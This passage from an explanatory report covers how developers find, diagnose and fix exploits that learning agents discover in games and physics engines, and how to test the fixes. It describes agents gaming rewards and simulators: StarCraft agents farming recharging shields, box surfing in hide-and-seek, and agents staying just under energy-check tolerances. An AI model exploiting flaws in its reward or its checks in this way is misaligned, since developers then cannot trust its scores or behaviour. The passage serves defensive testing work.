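The Bergdahl and Gordillo teams at EA both used maps made for research. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when the company used learning agents to test Battlefield 2042 and the 2023 version of Dead Space.

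EA had a strong reason to automate game testing. Testing the 601 features of an earlier game, Battlefield V, by hand would have taken about half a million hours, or roughly 300 years of work for one person. Scripted bots already did much of this testing, but they couldn't fly helicopters well. Early in development the helicopters were hard to steer even for expert humans, and the developers kept changing how they flew. Dead Space had a similar difficulty in its zero-gravity sections.

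The researchers trained agents to follow a series of points through the air and, in Battlefield, to take off and land. The bots remained scripted except when they got into a helicopter, where the learned policy took over. The researchers trained 250 agents at once in Battlefield, a multiplayer game that can hold many players in one session, but only seven in Dead Space, which is single-player.

These agents earned reward for staying close to a route, so they weren't looking for exploits as the NHL agents were. They let the testing system reach parts of the game that the scripted bots couldn't, which raises the chance of finding a fault. Gillberg and colleagues don't report how many bugs were found, so the deployment shows that this kind of testing is practical but not how productive it was.

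They found it "virtually impossible" to keep up with a game under development, so they recommend starting from a stable copy and accepting updates only once training works. Even then, new versions will almost certainly require retraining. When they ran the game faster than normal to save time, parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of the session because the physics engine couldn't check collisions properly at that speed. Anyone who speeds up a game to search for exploits should reproduce each one at normal speed before asking a developer to fix it.

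### Language models as testers

Learning agents need training for each game and often again for each build, and they can't describe what is wrong. A language model can start playing from written instructions and report anything that looks odd, taking over part of the human judge's work.

*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, a game tester built with the Chinese studio NetEase. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The software turned the state of the game into a short description, such as "low health", and gave the model about five sensible actions to choose from. After 20 actions without progress, it prompted the model to consider what had gone wrong and whether a bug might be the cause. Separate monitors checked for crashes and unusual delays.

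The researchers tested TITAN on 20 tasks in two commercial online role-playing games, using bugs from the developers' own records. TITAN completed 95% of the tasks, compared with 82% for a rebuilt version of Wuji and 100% for three professional human testers. It found 15 bugs, more than Wuji (seven or nine) or the humans (three or five), for whom the paper gives two different counts. I would give little weight to the human figures.

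The three testers were new to both games and focused on finishing the tasks, which isn't how a tester hunting for bugs would play. TITAN also had a false alarm rate of 30%, so a person still had to check its reports. Wang and colleagues write that eight testing teams have adopted TITAN.

TITAN found four previously unreported bugs. One let a character pass through walls and floors into an area the game doesn't draw, because a missing asset had kept the collision data from loading. In another, a quest that required six kills sometimes ended after five.

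Newer models need less support. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) of Riot Games describe Buddy, a tester they built from standard components. They tried it on Dogwood, an unpublished role-playing game made for research, so the models couldn't have read a walkthrough. For the bug test, they prepared 48 quests, each in a normal version and a version with a planted bug. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which had access to the source code and the list of planted bugs, judged Buddy's reports.

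| Model | Planted bugs found (of 48) | Unplanned bugs found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 3 | 3 of 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 10 | 2 of 74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 11 | 0 of 67 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 10 | 6 of 56 |

The gap between the models may be partly due to time, since Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per quest and the other two had 30. Even the best two missed 17 planted bugs. Astra also found 11 unplanned bugs with no false reports, a large improvement on TITAN's false alarm rate, although the games and the judging were different.

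Most of the planted bugs were obstacles, such as a missing quest item, or flaws in presentation, such as misleading directions. An exploit usually makes a game easier, and a model told to finish a quest and report problems may not report a shortcut. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Maniar and Banatt measured how well their testers find exploits specifically. Buddy also plays mainly through commands such as "go to this place" and "talk to this character", which the game carries out. This design makes Buddy reliable and cheap to run, but gives the model little chance to press against a wall at an odd angle or mistime a jump. The NHL agent controlled both sticks directly, so it could try far stranger movements.

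Models that play through the screen have more freedom but still do worse than humans. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a test on 20 games in which such models succeeded on 68 to 76% of tasks within ten tries, compared with 92% for humans. The models failed mostly on timing and small buttons. The survey also covers an experiment in which six small models explored 3D worlds and a stronger model then reviewed their recordings. Together they completed 56% of the auditing tasks, about the same as the stronger model working alone, at less than a quarter of the cost. Human auditors completed about 83%.

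### No record across builds

To tell whether patching makes exploits rarer or only subtler, we would need to know, over many rounds, what a searcher found in one build, what the developers changed, and what the same searcher found in the next build. Almost none of these studies publishes such a series. Fuchs and colleagues searched a single outdated build. Gordillo and colleagues show one corner of one map before and after a fix, and the reports on Wuji and TITAN give totals rather than results for each build.

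Lei Ma and colleagues proposed in 2020 to use reinforcement learning for regression testing of online role-playing games, and newer tools focus their tests on code that has changed. Maniar and Banatt convert Buddy's successful playthroughs into scripts that can run on later builds without a language model. One script finishes all of Dogwood in 7.6 minutes. These methods can detect when something has stopped working, but a script that repeats a known route will find a new exploit only by accident.

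Studios have good reasons for not publishing more. A list of exploits is useful to cheaters, and a game in development can change every day. A newly found exploit may have been there all along while agents used a more rewarding one, or a recent patch or an unrelated feature may have introduced it. It would be hard to tell which from ordinary production records.

A frozen copy of the game would make it much easier to see what agents find after a patch. EA could fix only the two dominant shots in one NHL build, run RAID again from several seeds, and repeat for a few rounds. At the speed Fuchs and colleagues report, each 30-agent search would take about two days on one PC, so the experiment would mostly take up developers' time.

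## Diagnosing an exploit and choosing the fix

A search usually leaves developers with a recording of an agent doing something odd. The recording may contain thousands of actions, most of them left over from random exploration. To find the fault, developers need to work out which few actions matter and how the engine responds to them.

They can start by replaying the run with the same build, starting state, random seed and actions. If the exploit doesn't recur, something missing from the recording must have contributed, such as the order in which parallel processors finished their work. Once the replay works, they can replace half of the actions with doing nothing and try again. If the exploit survives, that half was irrelevant. If it fails, they restore those actions and try the other half, then quarters and so on, until every remaining action is necessary. (Deleting actions outright would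 shift all the later ones in time, which can break an exploit that depends on timing.)

A short recording makes it practical to change one condition at a time. The results often point to a particular kind of fault:

| Change | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the time step | Energy gain per second roughly halves | The rule that updates positions and velocities |
| Halve the time step | Speed needed to pass through a wall doubles | Contact tests only at the end of each step |
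| Halve the time step | Launch speed from the same overlap doubles | The push that separates overlapping bodies |
| Double every mass | Acceleration halves | A force of fixed size, such as a character's move force |
| Move the scene far from the world's centre | Exploit appears or gets worse | Round-off |
| Shift the start by a few centimetres | Exploit disappears | A gap or bad shape at one spot in the level |

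The separating push is the most likely cause of the parcel flying over the fence if doubling every mass leaves the launch speed unchanged and halving the time step doubles it. The developers can then log the total energy at every step, find the step where it jumps, and see which bodies were touching.

Some exploits can be traced to a single calculation. In a case that Lehman and colleagues collected, an evolutionary search for ways to brake a landing aircraft caused an overflow in the force calculation, meaning that a number grew too large for the memory set aside for it. In other cases nobody finds the cause. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2018) evolved an agent that finished the first round of the Atari game Q*bert in a way that kept the next from starting. The platforms blinked and the agent collected close to a million points, and the researchers wrote that they didn't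 know why.

### Recognising a fault

Someone also has to notice the exploit. The StarCraft II agents had been leaving their fighting to the game's built-in player for a while before anyone noticed. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the team saw the rewards going up and thought the agents were learning to fight. The researchers discovered the exploit only when they looked at the agents' behaviour.

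Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, measured how well software recognises physics faults from video alone. They collected 500 game clips with faults, mostly from YouTube, and 500 without. They sorted the faulty clips into 17 categories by the physical law each one violated. Gravity violations, such as a police car hovering above a street, made up 40%. Other violations of Newton's laws made up 28.2%, impossible bodies 13.8%, and objects passing through each other 13.2%.

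These shares probably overstate funny, easily seen faults, since those are the ones players post. The categories also describe symptoms, which can have different causes. A hovering car could be resting on an invisible collision shape, or the engine could have stopped updating it. In one clip, a person runs inside a stationary kayak and the kayak moves forward. Li and colleagues classify this as spontaneous motion, but the fault looks much like the one behind box surfing, where the engine pushes a character forward without pushing anything else backward.

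The most accurate detection method was to ask Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, to rate how natural each clip looked on a five-level scale. This classified 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed 38% of the faulty clips and wrongly flagged about 24% of the clean ones. With a plainer prompt, Gemini's accuracy fell to 56.8%. Li and colleagues also report 89.5% accuracy for a Gemini prompt on the related task of identifying which law a clip violates. The two scores are probably not comparable, since a model would presumably have to detect a violation before it could identify the law.

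Human inspection also has limits. Li and colleagues surveyed 32 software practitioners, and 87.5% said physics faults are hard to see with the naked eye. Even so, 84.4% relied on visual inspection at least sometimes. Most respondents had no more than two years' experience and only 18.8% were familiar with physics engines, so specialists may do better.

Comparing a suspicious scene with normal footage can help. In *RefGlitch-Bench*, Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of visual fault in a shooting game and asked models to judge single frames. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was right 65% of the time with the test frame alone, 77% when it also saw a hand-picked clean frame of a similar scene, and 70% when software picked the reference frame. For example, it overlooked a robot's missing arm until it saw the robot with both arms. But the extra frame made Gemini 3 Flash Preview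 less accurate, because the model began to flag most frames whether or not they were faulty.

*Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, using 5,238 player videos from 120 games. Models have to describe each fault and say when it occurs. The best unaided model scored 26% on F1, a measure that combines the share of faults found with the share of reports that are correct. A flying boat may be a fault in one game and normal in another. The researchers built a system in which a model considers innocent explanations before it reports a fault, and this raised the average score of six open models from 14% to 36%. Newer models may do considerably better, but they will still need to know what the designers intended.

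### Testing an engine against physical laws

Developers who can read positions and velocities from the engine don't have to rely on video. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) describes a fuzzer that uses these values to test physics engines without an agent or reward. It works on engines that can calculate gradients, which describe how a small change to a simulation's starting state would alter its final state.

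PhyFu relies on a fact about motion that is frictionless and not chaotic. Under the same forces, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state. The test goes as follows:

1. Start from a state that a person has checked, run the engine with varying forces and collect the states it passes through.
2. Pick one of these states, apply a random force and simulate to the end.
3. Change the starting positions and velocities slightly and simulate again with the same force.
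4. Use the engine's gradients to adjust the changed start until both runs end in nearly the same state.
5. If the endings never come together, report a gradient error. If they match but the starts are still clearly different, report an error in the motion.

The first step is needed because random starting states are often impossible. When Xiao and colleagues set a robot arm's joints at random, over 70% of the positions were invalid, such as ones with the palm inside a hard surface. Google's Brax engine gave no warning when it simulated an arm with its palm under the ground. The fuzzer also prioritizes states far from those that have already passed the test, which typically raised the number of errors found by 30 to 40%.

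Xiao and colleagues ran 80,000 inputs on Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi and Nimble, and 5,932 of them (7.4%) triggered errors. There are far fewer bugs than errors, since one bug can affect many inputs. By the time they wrote the paper, they had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. Most of the errors were in gradients. Wrong gradients can mislead training but don't by themselves let an agent move in impossible ways.

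Two of the traced bugs did affect motion. Nimble applied the push between colliding objects twice when several collided at once, and Brax modelled contact only at the end of each time step. A user had independently run into the Brax problem after getting poor training results. The developers called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators".

PhyFu can't test friction, because friction breaks the rule it relies on. Two boxes that slide at different speeds can come to rest at the same spot. It also can't detect when a rule is missing, as when one side of a yard has no fence. An engine could therefore pass all its tests and still contain exploits that involve friction or missing rules.

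### Deciding whether to fix it

Developers may understand an exploit and still leave it in, as OpenAI did with box surfing. Backus (2025), in *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, retells a case from the researcher Švelch about two games by the same company. In the first, the developers quickly patched a bug that let players bypass in-game purchases and gain an unfair advantage over others. In the second, a bug let players collect levelling materials with slightly less time and effort than normal, and the developers declared it a feature.

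The company also sold those materials, but buyers received them instantly, so the bug didn't replace the purchase. Commercial interest seems to have influenced the decision, but the first bug was also a clearer departure from normal play, so it's hard to know how much the money mattered.

Backus interviewed six players, recruited through acquaintances, about bugs in general. They objected to exploits that spoiled a multiplayer game for someone else, but often enjoyed harmless accidents, at least until they had seen the same one many times. So small a sample can't represent all players, but the same distinction appears in speedrunning, where players compete to finish a game as fast as possible. Speedrunners look for glitches and share them, but keep separate categories for runs without them. A research team could likewise leave an exploit in and report scores with and without it.

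The right response to an exploit depends on what the agent is being trained for. If engineers plan to put the policy into a real robot, the exploit is harmful even if nobody minds it in the simulator, because the robot will rely on physics that doesn't exist. If researchers want to see as many strategies as possible, the exploit may be the most interesting result.

### Fixing the world

The same exploit can have several fixes that leave different things open. Take a small object moving at 20 metres per second in an engine with a time step of 0.01 seconds. It covers 0.2 metres per step, so it can skip a wall 0.1 metres thick if the engine tests for contact only at the end of each step. From a random starting position, a point-sized object would skip the wall half the time. An agent that learns exactly where to start could skip it every time. The object has to exceed a certain speed:

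minimum speed = wall thickness / time step = 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 metres per second

A time step ten times smaller raises this to 100 metres per second and takes about ten times as much computation. The object at 20 metres per second no longer gets through, but the fault remains. The exploit can return if an agent finds a way to go faster or a designer builds a wall 1 centimetre thick, which an object can skip at just over 10 metres per second even with the smaller step.

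Continuous collision detection addresses the cause by testing the object's whole path instead of just its end points. If the object is 0.05 metres from the wall, it arrives after 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 seconds, a quarter of the way through the original step. The engine can stop it there or make it bounce, whatever its speed. This protects only the pairs of objects that the engine tests this way. Box3D skips pairs of moving bodies by default, so a robot might still throw a parcel through a moving door.

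A level designer could leave the engine alone and make the wall 0.3 metres thick, which blocks anything slower than 30 metres per second. This takes almost no work but protects only that wall. A speed limit of 10 metres per second would protect every wall at least 0.1 metres thick, but it would rule out fast balls that the designers might want.

The boundary fix in StarCraft II stopped the built-in player from taking over. The published version also removes another kind of outside help. In the normal game, idle units fight back automatically when an enemy attacks. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan and colleagues (2019) gave the agents copies of the units with this response switched off, and left the enemy's units unchanged. It isn't clear whether this was part of the boundary fix, but it prevents agents from relying on units to fight back automatically anywhere on the map.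 It also makes the agents' units behave differently from those in the real game. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to compare learning methods, not to master StarCraft.

An opponent or simulator that is itself a trained network has no faulty line of code to correct, so developers may retrain it instead.

### Fixing the reward

The StarCraft agents also exploited their reward. It paid them for damaging the enemy's health or shields, and the shields of one of the game's races recharge. The agents learned to let the enemy recover and then shoot it again. A large bonus for winning wouldn't necessarily stop this, because the agents could collect points from the shields first and win at the end. The designers could instead subtract a point whenever an enemy regains one. Removing 50 shield points, waiting for them to recharge and removing them again would then earn

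50 − 50 + 50 = 50,

the same as removing them once. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers patched the exploit but don't say how.

The order of events is also uncertain. Dharna and colleagues place the escape from the controlled area after the shield patch, but Foerster places it in the first experiments, before the team added rewards for intermediate progress. The two exploits are therefore weak evidence that patching one exploit leads agents to find another.

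The fix for an agent that played Pokémon Red was simpler. Its developer, Whidden, rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from all the screens it had stored, to encourage it to explore. In the starting town, moving water, flowers and passers-by kept changing the screen enough to earn rewards, so the agent stayed there. Whidden raised the difference required for a reward, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

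Raising the threshold meant changing one number, and the engine needed no repair because the animations were there by design. But the fix works only while animations change the screen less than new places do. A busier animation could still pass the higher threshold, and the agent would earn nothing for entering a new cave that looks much like an old one. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent that observed objects instead of pixels would ignore the exact shape of a flower, but might find another way to keep triggering the novelty reward.

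### Ending the attempt early

In simulated walking tasks, the software usually ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because the thrashing after a fall would otherwise count against the good steps that came before it.

In an account that Dharna and colleagues include, Batra and colleagues removed the limit from a humanoid robot to see what would happen. They were searching for many different gaits, sorted by the share of time that each foot touched the ground, and had assumed that zero for both feet was impossible. The robot immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, and its feet hardly touched the ground.

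These researchers considered the slide a discovery, but for someone who wants a robot to walk, it means that the height limit had only suppressed this way of moving, which could return whenever somebody relaxes the limit. The limit also rules out legitimate behaviour, such as crawling or getting up after a fall.

Ending an attempt when the agent falls can create a new exploit. If the agent loses one point per step and expects to spend another 100 steps without reaching its goal, it can avoid losing 100 points by falling over now. The designers would then have to add a penalty for falling or remove the penalty for each step.

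### Adding randomness

Developers can also make an exploit harder to repeat exactly, which is useful for Atari games because their code is hard to change. Almost all of these games are deterministic, so the same actions from the start always produce the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues (2017) tested the Brute, a program that mostly repeats the best sequence of actions it has found so far. They then introduced sticky actions, which create a 25% chance at every time step that the game receives the agent's previous action instead of its new one.

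The table compares the Brute's average scores with those of DQN, a neural network that learns to respond to what is on the screen:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's barely changed. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for such research, later tested DQN and a stronger learner called Rainbow. It found that sticky actions typically lower scores, though Rainbow still outscored DQN. So the randomness somewhat reduces the scores even of agents that don't memorise.

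Sticky actions work best against exploits that depend on exact timing, but a large enough payoff can outweigh the lower chance of success. Suppose the blinking platforms in Q*bert required ten new actions, each on an exact frame. (The real number isn't known.) The chance that all ten would go through on time is

0.75¹⁰ = 5.6%.

Lehman and colleagues report that evolved agents raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. Even if every failed attempt scored nothing, an agent that kept trying the exploit would average about 56,000 points, more than twice the old record. The average would fall below 24,000 only if the exploit required at least 13 exact actions. An exploit that tolerates mistakes might score almost as much as before. In the same game, an agent could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge by jumping off with it, scoring points without losing a life. An agent that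 watches the screen can wait for the enemy and try again if it mistimes a jump.

Random starting positions interfere less with the agent's control, but the game is still deterministic after the start. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well under this method, and that agents can exploit bugs with perfectly timed actions. Replacing some actions with random ones interferes more, since one wrong move in Q*bert can send the character off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can probably cancel a move before the character reaches the edge.

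### Checking energy and momentum

An engine can also check its results at every step and stop the simulation or withhold reward when a check fails. For instance, total energy should not rise by more than the motors and other known forces supply.

An energy check would catch a fault like Nimble's double push. In a simplified case, two 1-kilogram balls meet head-on, each moving at 1 metre per second, and bounce perfectly. Each should reverse direction, a change of 2 metres per second. If the engine applies the push twice, the change is 4 metres per second and each ball leaves at 3 metres per second, so their combined energy rises from 1 joule to 9. Xiao and colleagues write that Nimble's bug doubled the system's total momentum, but here the total stays at zero because the extra pushes are equal and opposite, so a momentum check would miss the fault.

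Box surfing, by contrast, would pass an energy check that allows for motors, because the move force adds energy just as a walker's muscles would. A momentum check would flag it, because the force pushes forward without pushing anything back, but it would also flag an agent walking normally across the floor. Neither check would catch the object that skips a wall, because its speed doesn't change.

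Checks also need some tolerance, because the engine's approximations create small errors. If a check allows energy to rise by 0.1% per step, an agent that learned to stay just under this limit could double its energy in about 700 steps, or less than 12 seconds at 60 steps per second. A limit on the total gain since the start of the round would be harder to get around.

### Three ways to stop box surfing

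A fix for box surfing can also remove legitimate behaviour. Designers could switch off the move force whenever an agent is off the floor. This would stop a seeker from riding a box, but it would also stop the seeker from walking across the top of one and stepping down into a fort. If ramps count as off the floor, agents couldn't climb them either. Designers could instead allow the force whenever an agent stands on something solid, but boxes are solid, so this would make surfing possible again.

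They could instead forbid agents from grabbing the box they are standing on, since surfing depends on holding that box. Agents could still walk on boxes and climb ramps, but a hider standing on a box could no longer hold on to it while a seeker tried to pull it away.

This fix might also leave a variant. A seeker could stand on one box, grab a second box behind it and push forward, so that the second box shoves the first. Take a 60-kilogram seeker, two 40-kilogram boxes, a friction coefficient of 0.2 and a move force of 300 newtons (invented numbers again). The floor can resist with at most

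0.2 × (60 + 40 + 40) × 9.8 = 274 newtons.

That leaves 26 newtons to move the whole group, which would accelerate at only about 0.18 metres per second squared. If the boxes were slightly heavier, the group wouldn't move at all.

The designers could also apply an equal backward push to whatever the agent is standing on. This corrects the cause, and the forward and backward pushes would cancel whether there is one box or two. But a seeker climbing a loose ramp would also push it backward and might send it sliding away. Seekers used ramps to enter forts long before they discovered surfing, so this fix could change the strategies that agents learn early on. The hiders might never need to lock the ramps, which could alter the whole sequence of strategies.

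### Causes and symptoms

Fixing the cause of an exploit seems clearly better than penalising its symptoms. If developers penalise one way of flinging a parcel, an agent can still use the others. In the hide-and-seek variant with food, each stricter penalty doubled the training that hiders needed to learn their trap, but none stopped them from learning it.

A penalty also depends on software that can detect the symptom. Suppose developers used the best detector in Li and colleagues' main test, with its 62% chance of catching a faulty clip. If an exploit gains *g* points and the detector catches it with probability *d*, a penalty *P* makes the exploit unprofitable when

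*P* > *g* / *d*.

At a 62% detection rate, the penalty has to be about 1.6 times the gain. This assumes that the misses are random, but a detector is likely to miss some kinds of fault nearly every time, and training will favour those. No penalty is large enough to deter an exploit that the detector never catches. The same detector would also punish about 24% of legitimate play.

There is still a good case for penalties. A developer can add one in minutes and remove it just as quickly. The engine's code, by contrast, may belong to another company, and tracing a fault in it takes time and expertise. PhyFu's thousands of failing inputs led to seven diagnoses, which suggests how hard this is. A change to a contact solver also affects every collision in the game, so old policies may stop working and old scores may no longer be comparable with new ones. Samvelyan and colleagues ask researchers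 who use their StarCraft battles not to alter the game's mechanics, so that results stay comparable. Some symptoms are also easy to measure exactly. In hide-and-seek, for example, the software could always check whether an agent was outside an 18-metre square.

The reward can also be the cause. Whidden's agent was watching flowers in a game that worked as intended, so it made more sense to change the reward than the engine. Repairing the cause matters most when an engine fault has many possible triggers and the searcher is strong enough to find them. A penalty can then be a stopgap while someone repairs the engine. The developers should remove the penalty before they test the repair, or they won't know whether the exploit is gone or the agents are only avoiding the penalty.

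## Testing whether a fix worked

Replaying the recording of an exploit is a sensible first test of a fix, but it is also the easiest to pass, and fixes fail often enough to justify harder tests. For example, suppose the developers of the parcel yard have capped the speed at which the contact solver separates objects. They replay the recording of the flying parcel, see the parcel stay on the right side of the fence, and close the bug report.

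### How often fixes fail

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs that had reached users of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. Developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the wrong fixes. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parallel tasks finish, 39% were wrong. That higher rate may matter for physics engines that divide their contact calculations among several processors.

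If fixes to a game engine failed independently at these overall rates, the chance of at least one bad fix among ten would be between

1 − 0.852¹⁰ = 80% and 1 − 0.756¹⁰ = 94%.

Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, report a much lower rate for security flaws in open-source software. Of 25,113 flaws with public patches, 1,646 had more than one patch. About half of these needed the same fix in several branches or projects. But in 641 cases the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug, which together make up about 3% of all the flaws. It's best to treat this figure as a minimum, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed, patched again and linked to the original record.

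Games have the same problem. *We'll Fix It in Post* (Truelove, de Almeida and Ahmed, 2021) examines 12,122 bug fixes from 723 updates to 30 popular games. In August 2019, the update notes for the online shooter Warframe listed a fix for an in-game test that players couldn't finish if they fell off the starting platform, and the September notes listed the same fix in the same words. The researchers searched for such repeats by comparing the wording of the notes and checking close matches by hand, so they would have missed a second attempt described differently.

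Crashes recurred most often. One developer explained that finding the one piece of code that passed bad data is easier than making sure every piece passes good data. Exploits were among the three rarest of the 20 bug types, perhaps partly because studios don't like to advertise them.

Someone deliberately looking for exploits has good reason to study the latest patch, because it points to a fault. Zero-days are flaws that attackers use before a patch is available. According to Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants among the 18 zero-days of early 2022, and Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, counted 17 among 41 for the full year. Her variants include old flaws that came back and similar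 mistakes elsewhere in a program.

Google's later reviews have larger totals but no count of variants. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports 97 zero-days for 2023, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025. The 2024 review also combined data from two teams and raised the total for 2022 from 41 to 62. If the larger total includes the original 41, the variant share for 2022 could be from 27% to 61%, depending on how many of the other 21 were variants.

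These shares suggest that a determined searcher will often try something close to an exploit that developers think they have fixed. They don't measure how often patches fail, because attackers never return to most patched flaws.

Fixes written by language models need the same checks. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, researchers asked two leading models to patch six known security flaws. Many of the patches failed, changed the program's behaviour or added new flaws, although guidance improved the results.

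### Five tests

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first:

1. Replay the recorded actions on the patched build.
2. Reproduce the strategy by hand or with a script, using small variations.
3. Continue training the policy that found the exploit.
4. Train new agents from several random seeds.
5. Check that legitimate play still works.

If the exploit reappears in any of the first four, the fix has failed or is at least incomplete. A pass is harder to interpret.

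### Replaying the recording

Once the recording replays reliably on the old build, developers can try it on the patched one, preferably from a state saved just before the exploit. If the replay starts much earlier, a change to the contact solver will slightly alter every collision along the way, and after a thousand steps the robot might not reach the crates. The replay would then pass without testing the fix.

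A clean replay from the saved state means that these exact actions no longer trigger the exploit from this exact position. The exploit might still work if the robot pushes a moment later.

Replaying the original exploit is much more informative when the exploit still works. *X.js* (2026) describes a collection of security flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The researchers ran each flaw's demonstration attack on the version that was supposed to contain the patch, and the attack still worked for 94 published advisories. Some of these cases may be harmless, for instance if the advisory gives the wrong version number. But two packages were still vulnerable in their latest releases, which users were downloading more than 980,000 and 500,000 times a week. Running the original attack on those releases would have revealed the problem.

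### Varying the exploit

Suppose the fence is 2 metres high and the developers have capped the separation speed at 3 metres per second. (These numbers are invented.) A parcel launched straight up at that speed rises by

3² / (2 × 9.8) = 0.46 metres,

so it no longer clears the fence from the ground. If the robot first puts it on a crate 1.6 metres high, it reaches 2.06 metres. The replay passes, but the exploit still works with one extra step.

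A script can try many such changes. Testing five values each for the parcel's height, its mass, the angle of the crates, the force of the push and its timing gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. At ten seconds each, they take just under nine hours at normal speed. The developers should run the same script on the old build. If it launches the parcel 400 times there and never on the patched build, the fix clearly had an effect. If it never launches the parcel on either build, the script can't test the fix.

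Testers can learn what else to vary from real patches that failed. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux file system whose developers tried to keep a number from getting too large by rejecting anything above a maximum. But the program could treat some very large values as negative, so they passed the check. The correct fix came 18 days later. Stone describes a similar mistake in an iPhone patch, which checked the upper limit of a size but not the lower one. If the parcel developers check only that the speed is below +3, a speed of −8 also passes, and the solver can fling the parcel in the opposite direction. Testing the solver in a mirrored copy of the yard would reveal this.

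Sometimes a patch blocks only the route used in the demonstration. Stone found cases of this in Windows and in Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, where attackers reached the original fault another way. In the yard, the robot might squeeze the parcel between a crate and a wall instead of between two crates. The same mistake can also appear in several pieces of code. Qi and colleagues describe three functions in one Linux file that had the same fault and each needed its own patch. A physics engine may have separate code for collisions between two boxes and between a box and a sphere, so the script should include both.

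If every variation fails, the strategy as the developers understand it no longer works within the ranges they tried. But they may have misunderstood why it worked, and a scripted test covers only the variations they thought to include.

### Continuing to train or starting again

A learning agent can search for variations of the exploit that the developers didn't think of. The policy that found the exploit can already collect a parcel and bring it to the crates. If a small adjustment restores the exploit, that policy will probably find the adjustment sooner than a new agent would.

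But a trained policy may have stopped experimenting. If it chooses its most likely action 99.9% of the time, and a variant needs three other actions in a row, the chance of trying them is at most 0.001³, or one in a billion per opportunity. An untrained agent choosing at random among ten actions would have a one in a thousand chance, although it would first have to learn to bring the parcel to the crates. Developers can make the old policy more random before they resume training, but it will lose some of what it has learned.

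Developers can also test whether the policy is able to adapt at all by continuing its training on the old build with a harmless change, such as slightly more slippery ground. If the policy doesn't relearn the exploit there, with the fault still present, its failure to do so on the patched build is only weak evidence that the fix worked.

OpenAI had to choose between continuing and restarting training for OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat the world champions at the strategy game Dota 2 in 2019. Over about ten months of training, the game received updates and OpenAI changed the agents' observations and network. The researchers carried the trained policy across more than twenty such changes, a process they called surgery. For some game updates, they started with most matches on the old version and gradually moved training to the new one.

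OpenAI later spent two months training a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final set-up. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five had evidently missed better ways to play, even though it had seen far more games. Part of the difference may be due to the changes made during OpenAI Five's training, and part to Rerun having well-tuned settings from the start.

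The result is a reason not to rely only on continued training, although OpenAI wasn't testing patches for exploits. Restarting after every change would have been impractical for OpenAI, since twenty restarts at two months each would have taken 40 months. When a search takes only an hour or two, developers can easily both continue training the old agent and train new ones from scratch. Continued training is better for finding close variants of the patched exploit, while new agents are more likely to find exploits that the old policy would never have tried.

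### How many clean runs are enough

A single new agent that doesn't find the exploit proves little. If each run finds it with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.5, four clean runs would happen by chance 6.25% of the time and five would happen 3.1% of the time. Developers who want this chance to be below 5% therefore need five runs. Rarer exploits take many more:

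| Chance that one run finds the exploit | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A run here means a separate training run, not one attempt at the game. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022) trained ten models for each method because separately trained models can learn different strategies. Each model then played 1,000 rounds. This counts as ten independent runs per method, not 10,000, because a model that hasn't learned a strategy is unlikely to find it by chance during testing.

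The value of *p* is usually uncertain too. If 11 of 20 runs found an exploit before the patch, the 95% confidence interval for *p* is about 32% to 77%. A cautious developer would use the lower end and require eight clean runs. If only one run ever found the exploit, the developer has hardly any basis for choosing a number.

Passing at the 95% level also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the fix worked. That depends on how often fixes fail. Suppose one in five fails, which is within the range that Yin and colleagues found, and a failed fix leaves *p* at 0.5. After five clean runs, the chance that the fix has failed is

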